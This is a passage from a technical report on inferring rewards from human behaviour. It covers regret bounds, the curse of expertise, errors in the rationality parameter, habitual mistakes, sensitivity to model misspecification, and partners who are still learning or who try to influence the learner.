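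In a second case, the partner's response only hints at the learner's best action. The learner's part of the reward is zero unless its action is close to a hidden direction $\theta_a$, so finding $\theta_a$ by trial and error would take very long. The partner's best action is a different direction $\theta_b$, but the learner knows that the two are similar. If they are similar enough, the response leads the learner directly to the region where its own reward varies smoothly, and ordinary methods can finish the search.

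An expert can also make learning harder. Zhao and colleagues call this the curse of expertise. If a self-driving car changes lanes aggressively, other drivers brake or swerve and prevent a collision, so the car never finds out that the manoeuvre was dangerous. In their mathematical version, the reward is

$$(1-b)\,\theta \cdot a + b\,(1-\Delta),$$

where $b$, between 0 and 1, is how far the partner takes over. If $\Delta = 0.1$, the partner takes over completely whenever the learner's action is worth less than 0.9, and the pair earn 0.9. All such actions look the same to the learner. With $d = 22$ features, only about one random direction in 170 million is good enough for the partner to leave it alone.

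The orders of growth of regret in these cases, ignoring logarithmic factors where the table gives a square root, are:

| Case | Learner sees the responses | Learner sees only rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the partner | $\log^2 T$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| A strong hint from the partner | $\sqrt{T}$ | At least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |
| The curse of expertise | At least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ | At least $T^{(d-4)/(d-2)}$ |

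With 22 features, the worst-case average regret under the curse falls no faster than $T^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds. If the partner let the learner choose $b$ as well, four times as many rounds would be enough.

The curse arises only if the partner is perfect. A Boltzmann-rational partner would take over more fully when the learner's action was worse, so the learner could infer from their responses how far each action fell short.

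Optimism can also keep a learner under the curse when one available action would end it. Zhao and colleagues modify the example so that the learner can do nothing for a round. The partner's best response then reveals $\theta$ completely, and the learner can play the best action from the next round on. Doing nothing earns 0.5 and the best action earns 1, so the learner gives up only 0.5, once, to get this information. But an optimistic learner never does so, because doing nothing can't earn 1 under any reward, and it keeps trying actions that might. This is compatible with the guarantees that Chen and colleagues prove for optimistic learners, because their bounds grow without limit as the partner approaches perfect rationality.

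## When the model of the partner is wrong

A learner that chooses its own questions uses its model of the partner both to predict which question will be most informative and to interpret the answer. If the model is wrong, the learner may ask poor questions as well as misread the replies. It may even seek out the situations where people behave least like the model.

### Overestimating β

Skalse and Abate proved that with unlimited data and no limit on the size of rewards, a wrong β changes only the scale of the inferred reward. But with only a few responses, a wrong β matters, and overestimating it is usually worse than underestimating it.

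Suppose the right push is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one and the partner has $\beta = 1$. There is a 32% chance that they push the wrong way at least twice in three pushes. A learner that knows $\beta$ then gives the wrong location a probability of 62% if two pushes were wrong and 82% if all three were, while one that assumes $\beta = 10$ gives it more than 99% in either case. If the partner has $\beta = 10$ and the learner assumes 1, three correct pushes leave the learner only 82% sure when it should be almost certain. It will reach the right answer but ask more questions than it needs.

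Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that when a partner makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the learner's assumed $\beta$ rises. After a mistake that loses 1 unit of value, this likelihood is at most 0.37 if the learner assumes $\beta = 1$ and at most 0.00005 if it assumes $\beta = 10$.

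They also argue that if the partner is perfect, the true reward fits the data best whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. But their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim doesn't hold in general. Suppose going east is better by either 0.1 or 1. A perfect partner always pushes east either way. A learner that assumes $\beta = 4$ expects that push with probability 0.60 if the gap is 0.1 and 0.98 if it is 1, so every push makes it more confident that the gap is 1. If the gap is really 0.1, the learner gets the direction of the preference right but overestimates its strength.

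In simulations, Ghosal and colleagues first estimated $\beta$ from 20 responses in which the simulated partner pursued known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the partner was very noisy, estimating $\beta$ first worked much better than assuming $\beta = 1$, and about as well as using the true value.

Fitting $\beta$ also helped with some systematic biases, reducing regret for short-sighted partners and for those who cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, but not for optimists. The best-fitting $\beta$ for optimists varied with the reward, so a value estimated on one task didn't carry over to another. Even when fitting helped, the fitted model often fell well short of one that described the bias correctly.

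### A separate β for each kind of answer

The assumed $\beta$ also affects which kind of question seems most informative. Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two places, and the partner could also go to eight other places worth nothing. At $\beta = 1$, letting them choose freely among all ten gives only 0.05 bits of information about where the prize is, because they usually pick an irrelevant place, while asking them to compare the two candidates gives 0.16 bits. A partner with a high $\beta$ rarely picks an irrelevant place, and their free choice can distinguish between many hypotheses at once, whereas a comparison never gives more than 1 bit. Ghosal and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, with comparisons more informative at low $\beta$ and demonstrations more informative at high $\beta$.

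The learner uses the model both to choose questions and to interpret the answers, and a further simulation tested these uses separately. The learner could ask for a demonstration, a comparison or an emergency stop, in which the partner halts the robot partway through its plan. The true $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, while the default model assumed 1 for all three. Using the correct values to choose questions made a large difference, because the default model undervalued comparisons. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of answer and the default $\beta$ was too high for all three. In that case, the correct values mattered more for interpreting answers than for choosing questions.

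Seven people also took part in a user study in which slippery controls made demonstrations difficult. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers estimated $\beta$ from four of the rewards and used that estimate to infer the fifth. Using the estimated $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner chose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison.

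These results cast doubt on the rule of always starting with a demonstration, and on using one $\beta$ for every kind of question, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did. But the calibration requires people to pursue a reward that someone else gave them, and they may be more or less careful when pursuing their own goals.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee for actively chosen environments to a partner who deviates slightly from the assumed model. They assume the partner behaves exactly as the model predicts for a slightly different reward, and that this reward is the same in every environment. The learner's loss then has an extra term that more demonstrations don't reduce. This term is of the same order as $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, the most value the partner loses in any available environment by following the slightly different reward instead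 of their own.

A wrong inverse temperature is one example. If the partner's is $\eta_{\text{true}}$ and the learner assumes $\eta$, then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{mis}} \leq \left(\frac{\eta_{\text{true}}}{\eta} - 1\right)^2 \max_e\; \theta^\top M_e(\theta)\,\theta,$$

where $M_e$ is the information matrix of environment $e$. Because the error is squared, halving the mismatch cuts the bound to a quarter.

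The result applies only to tiny deviations. When features have length at most 1, the nearby reward must be within $1/(\eta H(H+1))$ of the true one, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. With the experimental settings of $\eta = 20$ and $H = 100$, this bound is about 0.000005. If the true weights have length 1, the learner's inverse temperature can be wrong by only about 0.0005%. The method may tolerate much larger errors in practice, but the experiments don't test this because the simulated partners followed the model exactly.

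The extra term has the same bound whichever environments the learner chooses, because one nearby reward explains the partner's behaviour in all of them. Active selection becomes riskier when the partner departs from the model more in some environments than in others. The active learner often chose mazes without a reachable goal, and the partner may depart from the model more in these, since a person might give up there instead of wandering at random.

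### Mistakes that repeat

In the Boltzmann model, the partner's errors are random and independent from step to step, but people have habits, and someone who takes a wrong turn today will probably take it again tomorrow.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who has taken route A to work for four days, although route B is shorter. If the learner is certain about the reward, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day, because earlier choices have no effect on its predictions. Their alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

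$$p(\pi) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, J(\pi)\right),$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total reward. The person draws one policy from this distribution and keeps to it. Each observed action therefore tells the learner which policy they drew, and after four days the model predicts route A.

Modeling the partner as having a fixed habit could also prevent the overconfidence that comes from counting one repeated mistake many times. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be east or north, the two pushes differ in value by 0.5, and $\beta = 4$. After ten northward pushes, the ordinary model gives east a probability of about two in a billion. Now suppose the partner has a fixed habit, with a 12% chance that it is the wrong one. The first push reveals the habit and the next nine add no information, so the probability of east stays at 12%. A learner with this model would have no reason to repeat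 a question, and would look for a different floor plan in which the habit might not apply.

The distribution covers every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current state and a random vector. Each value of the vector produces a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn high rewards while being as varied as possible. They then train a second network on thousands of simulated episodes to predict a person's next action from their earlier ones.

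The ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance in recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, in three kitchens. The new model predicted them almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchen. Assistants trained with the new model also worked better with simulated human players than assistants trained with the ordinary one. However, letting the assistant remember the player's earlier actions made little difference, so the improvement may have come from training with a variety of partners.

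The reward was known in all of these tests. A learner that doesn't know the reward has a harder problem, because four days on route A could reflect either habit or a preference for route A. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave this for future work.

### How small errors can reverse a preference

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives negative results that cover a wide range of response models. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0, when the rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are exactly opposite.

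Their first result is that, in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, two almost identical policies can come from rewards with almost opposite rankings. With $\beta = 4$, the partner goes east 51% of the time if going east is better by 0.01, and 49% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. A slight bias towards one side could hide the difference. In this environment the mistake would also lose very little reward, which the scale doesn't reflect.

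The other results concern the model's parameters. If the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward can differ from the true one by at least 0.5 on the scale. In the two rooms where a push east always leads to the east room, suppose the partner has $\gamma = 0.9$ and gets 0.5 for every push east, but the learner assumes $\gamma = 0.89$. The learner can explain the behaviour equally well by a reward of 89.5 for pushing east and a penalty of 100 for each step in the east room, since $89.5 - 0.89 \times 100 = 0.5$. At the true discount factor, that reward makes a push east worth $89.5 - 0.9 \times 100 = -0.5$, so the optimal choice under it is to go west.

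The same can happen if the transition probabilities are slightly wrong and rewards can depend on the next state. Suppose a push leads to one cell with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. If reaching the first cell gives a reward of 300 and reaching the second gives −700, the push has an expected reward of 0. If the true probabilities are 0.71 and 0.29, its expected reward is 10.

These examples need large rewards that almost cancel. A learner can exclude them by limiting how large rewards can be or how many features they depend on. Skalse and Abate suggest that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward must still be among those the learner allows.

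### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they start with a negative result. When actions are continuous, a partner can differ very little from the learner's model and still cause a squared error in the reward parameters more than half the largest possible. The proof works by raising the probability of the exact actions in the data and of almost nothing else. These narrow spikes hardly change the policy as a whole, but they determine which reward fits the data best. Hong and colleagues consider such a partner unlikely in practice.

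Their positive result rules out these spikes by assuming that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2\right] \;\leq\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{true}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{model}}(\cdot \mid s)\right)\right],$$

where $\tilde{\theta}$ is the learner's estimate, $\theta^*$ contains the true parameters, and the average on the right is over the states the partner visits. If the model comes twice as close to the partner's behaviour by this measure, the bound on the squared error halves.

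The assumption is strong because it must hold in every state. The jail cell described earlier violates it, since the partner's actions there are the same whatever the reward. Hong and colleagues also assume that a single reward fits the data best. Skalse and Abate say this is false in most real cases, and they also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward can change its parameters a lot without changing the best behaviour, and negating a tiny reward reverses the best behaviour while barely changing the parameters.

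In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the model of the partner. In small grids, they simulated partners who were short-sighted or misjudged how the environment worked. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the simulated partners misjudged how the environment worked or were still learning to play. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The learner's estimate of where these people were trying to land improved as the researchers moved its model from near-perfect play towards the way they actually played.

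In all these experiments, the learner had only one unknown number to find, either the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. This leaves little room for the large cancelling rewards in the negative results. The experiments support using an imperfect model when the reward has very few unknowns, but they are weak evidence for using one when the learner must find a separate reward for each of 392 states.

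The bound also suggests that active querying can help by choosing informative environments, which have a larger $c$ and so make a given error in the model less harmful. But if people also behave less predictably in those environments, the divergence on the right-hand side grows, and the learner may end up with a worse estimate.

### Partners who misread the commitment

A partner who misreads the learner's floor plan responds correctly to the wrong environment. Hong and colleagues study this kind of error under the name of false internal dynamics. If the partner follows the entropy-regularised model and their beliefs about the transition probabilities are off by at most $\Delta$ in any state, the divergence in their bound is at most

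$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal{A}|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this is $800\,\Delta$. If the partner thinks a door opens 80% of the time when it really opens 70% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.2 and the bound is 160. But the divergence can't exceed about 21 in this setting whatever the partner believes, so the bound is uninformative.

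Misreading can also make an active learner do worse than a passive one. Suppose a plain floor plan gives a gap of 0.4 between the two pushes, and a complicated one gives a gap of 0.75. At $\beta = 4$, the learner expects 0.35 bits from the first and 0.72 bits from the second, so it presents the complicated plan. If the partner reads that plan backwards, they push the wrong way 95% of the time, and each wrong push leaves the learner 95% sure of the wrong location. With the plain plan, the partner would have pushed the right way 83% of the time. A learner that used both plans would probably get conflicting answers, which could alert it to the problem.

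A partner may also fail to notice an option. If they overlook an open door, the learner may conclude that they don't want what is behind it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies errors about which options the partner was choosing from. Skalse and Abate report that these errors can have catastrophic effects.

One remedy is to infer what the partner believes as well as what they want. Hong and colleagues cite 2018 work by Reddy, Dragan and Levine in which learning people's mistaken beliefs about the dynamics led to more accurate reward estimates. But this requires an assumption about the kind of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to recover both the reward and the response model from one set of behaviour. A simpler precaution is to use only commitments that people can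 read easily, even if others score higher under the model.

### Partners who are still learning

A partner may not yet know what they like. Someone might try several genres of film before discovering that they prefer thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a learner that watches such a partner without seeing their rewards, and consider two models of how the partner improves.

In the first case, the learner knows only that the partner chooses with average regret tending to zero. The learner can predict at every step that the partner's latest action is the best one. When there is only one state and rewards are between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these predictions is at most the partner's total regret plus 1. With several states, the learner remembers the partner's latest action in each, and the loss beyond the partner's regret is at most the number of states.

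No method can guarantee that the learner will discover how much the partner values actions the partner doesn't choose. A partner who always chooses thrillers might dislike every other genre or enjoy all genres equally. Both explanations are consistent with zero regret, so the error in the learned reward may never shrink.

In the second model, the partner is Boltzmann-rational with respect to their current estimates of the rewards, and those estimates converge to the truth. The learner treats the frequencies of all the partner's past actions as Boltzmann probabilities and inverts them as usual. If the errors in the partner's estimates add up to at most about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps, the learner's total error also grows like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so its average error tends to zero.

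The bound also contains the inverse of the smallest action probability. With four actions, $\beta = 4$ and a smallest probability of 0.05, it still allows an error of about 0.7 in an action's reward after 10,000 choices. The learner may also be able to match the partner's eventual Boltzmann policy at a similar rate, but this is an open conjecture.

This learner only watches, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what it could gain by acting. In the maze, changing the doors might make the problem worse. If the partner needs several attempts to get used to each floor plan, a learner that presents a new one every episode will see only their earliest and least reliable behaviour. Repeating a plan until the partner's responses stabilise would avoid this, although the repetitions would get a lower standard information score.

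### Partners who try to influence the learner

The models so far treat the partner's behaviour as a response to the reward and the environment. A partner who knows the learner is studying them may also care what it concludes.

In the side-room example, the west room is worth 1 point per step and the east room 2. If the learner opens only the west door, a partner who thinks only about this episode goes in and earns 9 points. A strategic partner might refuse to move and earn nothing, so that the learner would conclude that the west room is worth no more than the starting room and open the east door next time. The partner would give up 9 points now and gain 9 in every later episode in which the learner would otherwise have opened the west door.

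The learner reaches the right commitment here through a false belief. If the east room later became unavailable, the learner would see no reason to open the west door, although the partner would still earn 9 by going in. The cooperative games described at the start of the report avoid this problem by having the learner interpret the partner's actions as teaching, but that interpretation would be wrong for a partner who only responds to the doors in front of them.
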